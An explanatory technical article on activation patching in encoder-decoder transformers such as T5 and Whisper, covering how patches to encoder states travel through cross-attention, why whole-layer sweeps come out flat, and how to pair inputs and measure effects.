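# Activation patching in encoder-decoder transformers: tracing information through cross-attention

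## Encoder-decoder transformers and activation patching

An encoder-decoder transformer is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, for example an English sentence into a German one or a speech recording into its transcript. It has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the source, and the decoder generates the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Information about the source reaches the decoder only through cross-attention, a component of each decoder layer.

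Activation patching is a way to find which internal parts of a network cause a particular output. An experimenter runs the network on one input, overwrites one of its intermediate vectors (an activation) with the vector from the same place in a run on another input, and lets the computation continue. If the output shifts towards the answer for the other input, the vector carried information that the output depends on.

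Researchers have used activation patching mostly on decoder-only models such as GPT, in which a single stack handles input and output as one sequence. Opinions differ on how far the results carry over to encoder-decoders. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, focus on decoder-only models but say most of their material is still relevant to encoder-decoders. Reusch and Belinkov (2025), who study document retrieval with an encoder-decoder in *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*, warn that the techniques and findings may not transfer because the training objectives and architecture differ.

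### The two stacks

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as an encoder-decoder model for translation. The encoder has six layers, each containing self-attention, which mixes information between positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which processes each position separately. The encoder's self-attention is bidirectional, meaning that each source token can draw on both earlier and later tokens, so the vector at "bank" in "the bank of the river" can reflect "river". The encoder runs only once per source.

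The decoder also has six layers and runs once for every output token. Its input is the decoder prefix, the output tokens so far. Each layer applies self-attention over the prefix, then cross-attention to the source, then an MLP. The decoder's self-attention is causal, so a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because the model has to predict the later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the forbidden attention scores to minus infinity, a technique that experimenters have since borrowed.

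Every sublayer adds its output to a running sum at its position, called the residual stream. The encoder has one stream per source token, and the decoder has one per prefix token. At the top of the decoder, an output matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the components' outputs are added together, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum with one term per component, which makes it possible to say precisely what a single component contributed.

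Normalization complicates the sum a little. The original transformer rescales the stream after every addition, while T5 and Whisper, two of the models described below, normalize only the copy that goes into each sublayer and do not change the sum itself.

The encoder states are the vectors in the encoder's residual streams at any layer. The encoder output, $H$, is the set of states after the last encoder layer and the final normalization, if the model has one. If the source has $n$ tokens and each state has $d$ numbers, $H$ is an $n \times d$ matrix.

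### One cross-attention head

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight of them in the original model. Take one cross-attention head in one decoder layer, and let $r$ be the decoder's residual stream at the current position (normalized first, in T5 and Whisper). The head has three learned matrices of its own and computes

$$K = HW_K, \qquad V = HW_V, \qquad q = rW_Q.$$

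Row $i$ of $K$ is the key $k_i$ of source token $i$, and row $i$ of $V$ is its value $v_i$. The vector $q$ is the query. With $d_h$ for the width of the head (64 in the original), the rest is

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

The scores $s_i$ measure how well the query matches each key. The softmax turns them into weights that add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. For three source tokens with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79 for the first and 0.11 for each of the others, so the output is mostly the first token's value. The sublayer then concatenates the outputs of all its heads, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds it to the decoder's residual stream.

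The query and keys determine how much weight an attention head gives each source position, and the values are the content it copies. A change in the source can therefore affect the head by changing these weights or the content.

For patching, the most important feature of these formulas is that $H$ has no layer index. Every decoder layer computes its keys and values from the same $H$, using its own $W_K$ and $W_V$. The largest Whisper model has 32 decoder layers with 20 heads each, so 640 cross-attention heads derive their keys and values from a single matrix. Decoder layer 3 has no special connection to encoder layer 3, and an intermediate encoder state affects the output only through its effect on $H$.

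In a decoder-only model, by contrast, a head in layer $l$ computes its keys and values from the residual streams after layer $l-1$, so early layers attend to a less processed version of the prompt than later layers do. In an encoder-decoder, every decoder layer, including the first, attends to the encoder's final output $H$, so a change to $H$ directly affects all of them.

### Patching in three runs

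The model T5 takes its instructions as part of the source text. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, give the example "translate English to German: That is good.", for which the right output is "Das ist gut." Suppose an experimenter wants to know where in the encoder the model represents the adjective. A second sentence, "That is new.", differs in one word and should give "Das ist neu." In both cases the decoder prefix is "Das ist", and the question is which token comes next. (Assume for simplicity that each adjective is one token.)

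1. In the donor run, the model processes "That is good." and the experimenter stores the encoder state at "good" after, say, layer 6 of 12.
2. In the recipient run, the model processes "That is new." and the experimenter records the logits for the next token.
3. In the patched run, the model again processes "That is new.", but after layer 6 the stored vector replaces the one at "new". Layers 7 to 12 carry on from this mixture and produce an altered $H$, which the decoder reads with the same prefix as before.

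If "gut" now scores higher than "neu", the state at that one position and layer contained enough information about the adjective to determine the translation. The experimenter can map these effects by repeating the third run for every position and layer.

To put a number on each effect, let $LD$ be the logit of "gut" minus the logit of "neu". The share of the effect recovered is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

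With made-up values of 4 for the donor run, −3 for the recipient run and 2.25 for the patched run, the share is 5.25/7, or 0.75. A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the donor's preference. The share can also fall outside this range; a negative value means the patch moved the output further from the donor's answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use this normalization and show that the choice of inputs and measure can change which components look important.

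Their setup tests whether a patch restores the clean answer. The donor run is a clean prompt with a known answer, the recipient run is a corrupted version, and the patch counts as successful if the clean answer returns. Reusch and Belinkov describe the opposite direction, where the patch disrupts the answer. The model runs on the clean prompt, an activation from another run is patched in, and the component matters if the right answer disappears. When both inputs are ordinary sentences, the same patched run restores "gut" and disrupts "neu", so whether it counts as restoring or disrupting depends on which behaviour the experimenter wants to explain. When the other input is noise, the two directions are separate experiments.

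Disrupting a component and restoring it can give different results. Suppose two heads both copy the adjective, and either one is enough for a correct translation. Disrupting one changes almost nothing because the other still supplies the word, but restoring either one brings the correct answer back. If the model needs both heads, disrupting one is enough to break the translation, and restoring only one has little effect. A small effect from either test alone is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role.

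A patch can blend the donor activation with the recipient's instead of fully replacing it. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025), a study of speech recognition models, uses the blend $(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{recipient}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{donor}}$, where $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary full replacement. The donor input is white noise, so the patches disrupt the recipient's computation.

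### Related interventions

Zhang and Nanda list causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and representation denoising as other names for activation patching. Here, *causal tracing* means only the method in which the experimenter corrupts the input, often by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the key words, and then restores clean states one place at a time.

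An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. *Path patching* lets the change reach only one chosen later component and holds the other routes at their recipient values. In an encoder-decoder, one could give the donor's $H$ only to the cross-attention of decoder layer 5, while all other decoder layers receive the recipient's $H$. Zhang and Nanda call the method "more surgical" and want it because, when they patched single heads in GPT-2 small, they missed several heads that earlier work had shown to matter for the task.

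*Ablation* does not use a donor run. It replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to test whether the model needs the component. Zero is simpler, but the component may never output zero in normal use. In that case, the drop in performance is partly due to later layers receiving unusual input.

*Attention knockout* blocks attention from one position to chosen others to test whether information flows along that route. As with a causal mask, the experimenter sets the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The remaining weights increase because the total must still be one, so blocking one source word in cross-attention gives the others more weight.

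The *logit lens* shows which tokens an intermediate state would favour, without altering the run. It applies the output matrix directly to that state, skipping the remaining layers. This works well for the decoder's residual stream, which normally feeds into that matrix. The model never applies the output matrix to encoder states in normal operation, so a token list read from them is harder to interpret.

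### The models

Google's T5 treats every text task as generating output text from input text, with the task named at the start of the input. The standard version has 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, 12 heads per attention sublayer, a width of 768 and about 247 million parameters, according to *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024), a paper on catching model errors. The largest version that Raffel and colleagues trained has 11 billion parameters. mT5 is a multilingual version of T5, pretrained on text in 101 languages.

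Researchers in Helsinki used the Marian toolkit to train OPUS-MT, a large collection of small, dedicated translation models, most of them for a single language pair. Meta's NLLB ("No Language Left Behind") is a single translation model that covers 200 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents NLLB's successor, OMT-NLLB, which has 3 billion parameters and translates from 1,600 languages into 250.

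OMT-NLLB grew out of a system whose encoder compressed the whole sentence into one vector, and the decoder's cross-attention read only that vector. With a single key, the softmax returns a weight of one whatever the query, and $H$ has no separate source positions to patch. Alastruey and colleagues removed the bottleneck and let the decoder attend to the full sequence of encoder states. Translation scores on the FLoRes+ benchmark rose slightly, from 49.7 to 50.1 ChrF++ (a measure of overlap with reference translations), before they retrained the encoder.

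Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, takes audio as its encoder input. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) cut recordings into 30-second segments and convert each into a spectrogram, a chart of sound energy by frequency, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds. Two convolution layers halve the resulting 3,000 frames, so $H$ has 1,500 rows. Each row represents 20 milliseconds of sound, so a spoken word spans many rows.

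Whisper also differs from T5 in receiving its instructions through the decoder, where special prefix tokens set the language, choose between transcription and translation, and switch timestamps on or off. T5 receives instructions such as "translate English to German" through the encoder. Patching $H$ can therefore change the task in T5, but it leaves Whisper's task tokens unchanged.

Glazer and colleagues patch Whisper large-v3, which has 32 encoder and 32 decoder layers. According to OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3* model card, it differs little from earlier large models, mainly in using 128 frequency bands instead of 80. A faster variant, large-v3-turbo, keeps only 4 decoder layers but loses little accuracy, according to *DiCoW* (2025), which describes a system built on that variant.

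*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says that decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoders for general-purpose work, but that encoder-decoders keep an advantage where input and output are clearly separate. Speech is one such case. In March 2026 Cohere (2026) released Transcribe, an encoder-decoder with cross-attention and 2 billion parameters, more than 90% of them in the encoder. It took first place on a public English leaderboard with an average word error rate of 5.42%, against 7.44% for Whisper large-v3. Several of its competitors instead attach audio input to a pretrained text model. Qwen2-Audio places the encoder output at the start of the decoder's input, so the audio passes through the decoder's layers like a prompt.

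Google has also changed cross-attention in its general-purpose line. The first T5Gemma had separate cross-attention in every decoder layer, while *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan et al., 2025) merges it with the decoder's self-attention in one module. The keys are $[X;H]W_K$ and the values $[X;H]W_V$, where $X$ is the decoder's own states and $H$ is the encoder output, so both sets of vectors pass through the same matrices and share one softmax. In a trial with an earlier model size, the merger lowered average benchmark performance by about 0.3 points. Keeping separate cross-attention but only in every sixth decoder layer lowered it by 1.3, which suggests that the decoder gains from reading $H$ at many depths. However, the comparison involves retrained models and doesn't show what any one layer reads.

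Current research uses the design; *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) works with T5Gemma 2 alongside the decoder-only Gemma 3. Patching encoder states works as before because all decoder layers still read the same final $H$, but interventions on cross-attention work differently. In T5 or Whisper, an experimenter can zero the cross-attention output and leave self-attention intact, and blocking one source token shifts its attention weight to other source tokens. T5Gemma 2 has no separate cross-attention output to zero, and blocking a source token shifts part of its weight to the decoder prefix.

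## How a change in the encoder reaches the output

In the translation example, the experimenter replaced the encoder state at "new" after layer 6 with the donor's state at "good". Six more encoder layers process that change before it reaches the decoder.

### From one source position to the whole of $H$

Write $e_j^l$ for the encoder state at source position $j$ after layer $l$. Leaving out normalization, the next layer computes

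$$e_j^{l+1} = e_j^l + \mathrm{Attn}_j(e_1^l, \dots, e_n^l) + \mathrm{MLP}_j.$$

Suppose a patch changes the state at position $i$. In the next layer, position $i$ keeps the change through the first term. The other positions change too, because their attention terms include the key and value of position $i$. A softmax gives every unmasked position some weight, so all $n$ states generally change after one layer, although a position that barely attends to $i$ may hardly change. In the example, the patch changes the states at "German" in the instruction, to the left of the adjective, and at the full stop to its right.

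The unpatched positions also influence the patched one. The states at "That", "is" and the full stop still come from the recipient's sentence, and by layer 6 they may hold information about "new". Layers 7 to 12 can carry this information back to the patched position, so the row of $H$ at the adjective usually matches neither the donor's row nor the recipient's.

Patches at later layers spread less. After layer 11 only one round of attention is left, and after layer 12 there is none, so a patch after layer 12 changes a single row of $H$.

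### From $H$ into every decoder layer

Let $d_t^m$ be the decoder's residual stream at prefix position $t$ after layer $m$. Again without normalization,

$$d_t^{m} = d_t^{m-1} + \mathrm{Self}_t^m + \mathrm{Cross}_t^m(H) + \mathrm{MLP}_t^m.$$

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) describes mT5 with nearly the same equations, but adds a layer index to the encoder states that the decoder reads. The index is misleading because, as the paper later explains, the same encoder representations are available at every layer of mT5's decoder.

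Both runs use the prefix "Das ist", and the decoder's state just before its first cross-attention depends only on that prefix. The queries in layer 1 are therefore identical in the recipient run and the patched run, so the change can enter only through the keys and values. Layer 1 then adds an altered cross-attention output to the residual stream.

Layer 2 also reads the altered $H$, but it computes its queries from a residual stream that layer 1 has already changed. From layer 2 on, the patch therefore affects each layer's cross-attention through its queries as well as its keys and values. Cross-attention also runs at the earlier prefix positions, and the decoder's self-attention can carry the patch's effects from those positions to the last one. In the standard T5, the patch affects 144 cross-attention heads at each prefix position.

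The decoder also uses the altered $H$ to produce every later output token. When the model generates freely and the patch turns "neu" into "gut", "gut" becomes part of the prefix, so the next tokens depend on it as well as on $H$. Supplying the same prefix in all runs removes this indirect effect through the prefix.

### The same patch in a decoder-only model

In a decoder-only model, a patch after layer $l$ can affect only the layers above $l$, at the patched position and those to its right. The layers up to $l$ have already processed the recipient's states, so the patch doesn't remove any information they copied to other positions.

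Nanda gives an example from GPT-2 small in *Attribution Patching*. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the answer becomes "John". Nanda patched the clean residual stream into the corrupted run at one position and layer at a time, and found that in early layers, patching at the second subject restores "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the position that restores it shifts fairly sharply to the final token. By then attention heads have moved the information there, so patching the position it came from no longer restores the answer.

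When a decoder-only model translates the prompt "English: That is new. German: Das ist", an experimenter can replace all the states of the English sentence, and no others, after layer $l$. The model gives the donor's answer if the replacement happens at the embeddings, but a replacement after the last layer has no effect because no later layer attends to those positions. The effect must disappear somewhere in between, and the depth where it does indicates when the necessary information had reached the German positions. The equivalent experiment on an encoder-decoder replaces all the encoder states, and its effect does not decline with depth in this way.

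Fierro and colleagues suggest that this difference shapes what models learn. In the two decoder-only models they studied, information about which fact to retrieve reached the last token before information about which language to answer in, while in mT5 both arrived at around the same layers. They propose that a decoder-only model benefits from attending to each piece of information at the layer where it is most salient, whereas mT5's decoder gains nothing by attending later, because the encoder states are the same at every decoder layer. This explanation fits the architecture, but mT5 also had a different training objective, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

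### Why a sweep over whole encoder states is flat

Let $E^l(x)$ be the matrix of all encoder states after layer $l$ for source $x$, and let $G_l$ stand for the rest of the encoder, including the final normalization. Then $H(x) = G_l(E^l(x))$ for every $l$. Let $D(H, p)$ be the logits that the decoder computes from $H$ and the prefix $p$. If the experimenter replaces all the encoder states after layer $l$ with the donor's, the patched run gives

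$$D\big(G_l(E^l(x_{\text{donor}})),\, p\big) = D\big(H(x_{\text{donor}}),\, p\big),$$

which is exactly the donor run's prediction. The layer $l$ has dropped out of the right-hand side. Every layer from the embeddings to $H$ therefore gives a recovered share of 1, and the plot is a horizontal line.

This is a case of a general result in causal mediation analysis, which studies how intermediate variables transmit the effect of a cause. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines the *total effect* of a change of input as the resulting difference in the output, and the *indirect effect* as the part that runs through a chosen set of intermediate variables. The two are equal if every route from the input to the output passes through those variables. With a fixed prefix, the complete set of encoder states at any one layer meets this condition.

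The result needs several things to hold:

- The decoder prefix must be the same in the donor and patched runs.
- The source mask, which tells the model which positions are real tokens and which are padding, must be the donor's. If the donor sentence is longer and the recipient's mask stays in place, the model ignores the extra tokens.
- The patch must cover the full residual stream. Replacing only the attention outputs or only the MLP outputs of a layer leaves the recipient's running sum in place.
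- The replacement must be complete. When a patch blends the two runs with $\alpha$ below 1, the next layer receives a mixture that neither run produced, and the result can vary with depth.
- Random operations such as dropout must be off.

Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the result also holds for the whole output. The first predicted token is the donor's, so the prefix for the second step is also the donor's, and so on to the end of the sentence.

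A flat line follows from the wiring and would appear even in an untrained network, so it doesn't show that the model represents the adjective equally well at every layer. It is useful for testing the code. If replacing every encoder state fails to reproduce the donor's logits, up to rounding error, something is wrong with the mask, the prefix or the patch itself. One likely cause is caching. Many implementations compute the cross-attention keys and values once and store them, and patching $H$ after that has no effect.

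### Patches that can localize

To learn where information sits, an experimenter has to leave some of the recipient's information in place, most simply by patching only one position. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) does this in a vision transformer trained to count objects. Its positions hold image patches instead of words, but every position attends to every other, as in a text encoder. Inserting a token of the additional object from a two-object image into the run on a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. By the later layers, other positions probably already encode the number of objects and outweigh the inserted token.

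A sweep at the position that receives information has the opposite shape. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports patches at a closing bracket, where the model has to use information about the most recent bracket still open. Recovery was essentially zero before the attention step in layer 1 and 100% immediately after it, which identifies that step as the point where the information arrives. Similarly, at any single position in an encoder, a falling curve suggests that the position's information has spread elsewhere, and a rising curve suggests that information has come in.

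An experimenter can also patch only part of a vector. If $P$ projects onto a chosen subspace, the patched state is

$$e_{\text{patched}} = e_{\text{recipient}} + P\,(e_{\text{donor}} - e_{\text{recipient}}).$$

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the simplest case, where the subspace is a single direction. Geiger and colleagues treat the general case, which they call a *distributed interchange intervention*. It converts the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between runs and converts back. Even when applied at all positions at once, a subspace patch can show differences between layers, because the remaining coordinates still carry the recipient's information. If $P$ is the identity, the patch replaces the full activations and the sweep again gives the same result at every layer.

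The remaining options restrict the patch to one head or one decoder layer. The table lists the main patch sites and what each patch leaves unchanged. The prefix is the same in every case.

| Patch site | Comes from the donor | Keeps its recipient value | The model recomputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder state at one position and layer | One vector $e_i^l$ | The other positions at that layer | Later encoder layers, $H$ and the whole decoder |
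| $H$ at one position | One row of $H$ | All other rows of $H$ | That position's keys and values in every decoder layer, and everything that depends on them |
| Keys of one decoder layer | $K$ in that layer | Its values and queries, and $H$ for the other layers | Attention weights in that layer and everything after them |
| Values of one decoder layer | $V$ in that layer | Its keys, queries and weights, and $H$ for the other layers | Head outputs in that layer and everything after them |
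| Attention weights of one head | The weights $a_j$ | The head's values | The head's output and everything after it |
| Output of one head | The vector $o$ | The other heads in that layer | The layer's combined output and everything after it |
| Whole cross-attention output of one layer | The sum of all its heads' contributions | The residual stream it joins, and $H$ for later layers | That layer's MLP and all later layers |

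Keys and values depend only on $H$, so a donor's keys and values contain information from the source and none from the decoder. Attention weights and head outputs also depend on the donor's query, which from layer 2 upwards reflects what earlier decoder layers read from the donor's source. If patching a head's output in layer 8 restores "gut", that head may have read the adjective from the source, or its query may already have contained the adjective because layer 5 read it.

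*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) separates these influences by recomputing a head's output with one value, key or query replaced and the others fixed. The paper does this for self-attention in decoder-only models, but the formulas also apply to cross-attention if the keys and values range over source positions and the queries over prefix positions.

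Nanda points out that patching the attention weights instead makes it possible to study where a head gets information separately from what it copies. Replacing a single weight means that the weights no longer add up to one. Replacing a single score before the softmax keeps the sum at one but shifts the weights of all the other positions. Replacing all of a head's weights for one query avoids both problems.

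Researchers often patch whole attention heads. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023) describes patching a model with cross-attention one head at a time and measuring how far each patch restored the difference between the correct and incorrect logits. Cross-attention heads typically had the largest effect, though decoder self-attention heads also mattered sometimes, depending on the task. The paper treats this as a way to choose heads for closer study, and it did not recover the full circuit.

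The flat-sweep result also has a decoder-side version. Replacing the cross-attention outputs of all decoder layers at all prefix positions with the donor's restores the donor's prediction exactly. The stream entering the first cross-attention is the same in both runs, so adding the donor's output makes it match the donor's stream, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Replacing the output of only one layer may not restore the prediction, because later layers still attend to the recipient's $H$ and can shift the prediction back towards "neu".

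### Changes in weights and changes in content

How does one head respond when its keys, values and query all change a little? Its output is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, so by the product rule

$$do = \sum_j a_j\, dv_j + \sum_j v_j\, da_j.$$

The weights come from a softmax, for which $da_j = a_j\big(ds_j - \sum_k a_k\, ds_k\big)$. Substituting this and using $\sum_j a_j v_j = o$ gives

$$do = \sum_j a_j\, dv_j + \sum_j a_j\,(v_j - o)\, ds_j.$$

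The first sum is the change in content. Each position contributes to it in proportion to the attention it already receives. The second sum is the change in routing, or how much the head attends to each position. Raising the score of position $j$ moves the output towards $v_j$ by an amount that depends on how far $v_j$ is from the current output. If all the positions carry the same value, moving attention between them does not change the output.

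Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same two terms to describe how training changes an attention head. In their version, the gradient for a score depends on how the value at that position compares with the attention-weighted average. The score gradients also add up to zero (*Architecture Before the Formula*, 2026), because adding the same number to every score has no effect.

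For a patch to $H$, both terms start from the same vector. If $h_j$ is row $j$ of $H$, then

$$dv_j = dh_j\, W_V, \qquad ds_j = \frac{q \cdot (dh_j\, W_K) + dq \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, Su (2026) obtains a similar split for a mechanism that attends over a network's earlier layers instead of over tokens and uses one vector as both key and value. Changing only the coordinates that don't affect the key's role in attention changes the content but not the attention weights. In cross-attention, $W_K$ determines which changes to $H$ affect the keys. In the standard T5, it maps 768 numbers to 64 for each head, so at least 704 independent directions in $H$ have no effect on that head's keys. A patch along one of these directions can still change the values. It may also change where another head attends, because each head has its own $W_K$.

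The term with $dq$ comes from the decoder. It is zero in the first layer, where the queries are the same in both runs, but generally nonzero in later layers, because earlier cross-attention has changed the decoder's state. A head in layer 8 can therefore change its attention even if it receives the recipient's original keys. A path patch that sends the donor's $H$ only to layer 8 leaves the recipient's query unchanged. It measures the layer's direct response to the source and excludes the changes that patching the whole of $H$ would have caused in earlier layers.

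### A worked example

The formula for $do$ is exact only for very small changes, and patches are often large. Take a head with three source positions, scores of 2, 0 and 0, and one-number values of 1, 0 and 0. The first position gets a weight of 0.787, so the output is 0.787. Suppose the donor differs only at this position, with a value of −1 and a score of 0. The four possible outputs are:

| | First score 2 (recipient's) | First score 0 (donor's) |
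|---|---|---|
| First value 1 (recipient's) | 0.787 | 0.333 |
| First value −1 (donor's) | −0.787 | −0.333 |

Patching only the value changes the output by −1.574, and patching only the score changes it by −0.454. These changes sum to −2.028, but patching both the value and the score changes the output by only −1.120. The gap of 0.907 is the change in weight multiplied by the change in value, $(0.333 - 0.787) \times (-2)$. The donor's score lowers the attention weight on the first position, so the new value there contributes less to the output.

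The effect of the score changes sign depending on which value is in place. The donor's score lowers the output by 0.454 with the recipient's value and raises it by the same amount with the donor's value. Routing therefore has no single share of the joint effect unless the experimenter specifies which values the head is reading. This is true even for one head with three positions, before any interaction between layers.

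The first-order formula is exact for the value patch, since the output is linear in the values. For the score patch it predicts $0.787 \times (1 - 0.787) \times (-2) = -0.335$, which is about a quarter too small. The error can be much larger. If the first score starts at 10, the head gives that position 99.99% of its attention, and the formula predicts that lowering the score to 0 will change the output by −0.0009. The real change is −0.667. The softmax is saturated at a score of 10, so a small change in score has almost no effect, and the formula estimates the effect of a large change by scaling up the effect of a small one.

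These errors matter in practice because *attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate run for every site. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. They found that saturated attention caused the method to miss many important keys and queries. They correct this by recomputing the softmax with the patched key or query and using the gradient only for what follows. In the example with a score of 10, this gives the correct −0.667. They tested decoder-only models but note that the formalism applies to other kinds.

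### Effects that cancel

The patch's effect on the final logits combines its effects along all the routes through the decoder, and some of these can offset each other. Suppose a patch to $H$ makes layer 4 contribute more to the logit for "gut", and layer 9, whose query now reflects that change, contributes less. The total effect can be small even though both layers' contributions changed a lot.

Kramár and colleagues found cancellation of this kind in decoder-only models. In two of the most serious cases that attribution patching had missed, a component's direct effect was about 5 and 12 times its total effect. When two large numbers nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the total look like zero. The researchers address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. They did not test encoder-decoders,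 but these seem at least as prone to the problem, because every decoder layer responds directly to the same $H$.

Adding up effects over positions can also hide them. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small by importance in two ways, summing either the signed scores over positions or their absolute values. The top 1% differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings that used the same method on different samples of data. For a patch to $H$, a total effect near zero across source positions doesn't show that the head ignores the source, because one word may push towards "gut" while another pushes just as hard towards "neu".

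## Matching the two runs and measuring the effect

The translation example used two sentences that differ in one token and gave the decoder the same prefix in both runs. Most real inputs are harder to pair. The experimenter has to choose a second input, match its positions to the first, choose the decoder prefix, and pick a measure of the effect.

### Lining up the sources

If the donor sentence were "That is very good." instead of "That is good.", a position-by-position patch would replace "new" with "very" and the full stop with "good".

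Most researchers avoid this by using pairs with the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted prompts, patches only after word replacements and misspellings, and drops any pair whose token counts differ. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) can generate the second prompt by swapping a word for another of the same part of speech, after checking that the new word is also a single token. Requiring equal token counts narrows the sample, because tokenizers split rare words into several pieces. In an encoder-decoder, this requirement applies only to the sources, so the two translations can differ in length.

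If the source lengths differ, the experimenter can match words by hand and patch the donor's adjective into the recipient's, even if their positions differ. Replacing all of $H$ together with the source mask works for any length but doesn't localize anything within the source. The experimenter can also patch on the decoder side. A cross-attention head's output has the same width regardless of source length, so with a shared prefix the experimenter can compare a 7-token source with a 12-token one head by head.

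Misalignment is harder to notice in audio. Whisper's $H$ always has 1,500 rows, so a patch between any two recordings runs without error. But if "good" starts 0.4 seconds into one recording and "new" starts 0.6 seconds into another, the words begin about 10 rows apart. Even two readings of the same sentence by the same speaker will differ in timing.

The experimenter can synthesize both sentences with fixed durations, or splice the new word into the original recording without moving anything else. For natural recordings, a forced aligner (a program that finds when each word of a known transcript starts and ends) can locate the two words. The experimenter then has to stretch or shorten one word's span to fit the other's. Stretching means interpolating between neighbouring vectors, which can create states that no recording would produce.

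### Choosing the second input

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version shows where it represents the language. In T5, changing "good" to "new" lets us trace the adjective, and changing "German" to "French" in the instruction lets us trace the target language. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploring and a wide range of prompts for testing a finished hypothesis.

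Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings avoids the need for a second sentence. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) still uses the common method, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing key words with similar ones, in decoder-only models of up to 6 billion parameters. In GPT-2 XL, they used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while word replacement gave a much weaker one. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, word replacement gave the more concentrated result.

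A second test by Zhang and Nanda, on GPT-2 small, suggests a reason. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The heads that copy the name normally give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. After noise was added to the second "John", they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the clean values of the earlier heads that steer this attention gave a recovered share of 1.04 with word replacement but only 0.49 with noise, so the noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend word replacement where possible.

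The noise level matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than in the original recipe, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing for patching to restore.

For audio, the usual substitutes are white noise, which Glazer and colleagues patch into Whisper, and silence. Neither contains words to align. White noise may put the encoder into states that speech never produces. Silence is a more ordinary input, but Whisper has a special token for audio without speech, so silence can affect whether it transcribes anything. With either substitute, the experimenter is comparing speech with its absence. To find where the model represents a particular word, they need a second recording in which only that word differs.

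Natural inputs don't guarantee natural internal states, though. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's states consist of two numbers and always lie within a circle of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on the circle, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, $1.41r$ from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured shifts away from natural states under three common kinds of intervention, including a form of subspace patching.

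Patching one encoder position can have a similar effect. The state at "good" is placed among states that already contain information about "new", a combination that might not arise from any sentence. According to Grant and colleagues, such a shift is harmless if the later computation ignores it, but harmful if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, because the model may then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

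The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks for this by measuring the Mahalanobis distance between a patched activation and the component's usual ones, which allows for how much each direction normally varies. It flags anything above 2. That threshold would be far too low for a full T5 state, because even a vector drawn from the fitted distribution has a typical distance of about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28. It is better to set the threshold using ordinary sentences that were not part of the fit.

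### Fixing the decoder prefix

With a forced prefix, the decoder receives the same output tokens in every run, regardless of what it would have generated. The natural place to measure the effect is the first token where the two unpatched translations differ, because both runs would have generated the same prefix up to that point. For "Das ist gut." and "Das ist neu.", that token is the third word.

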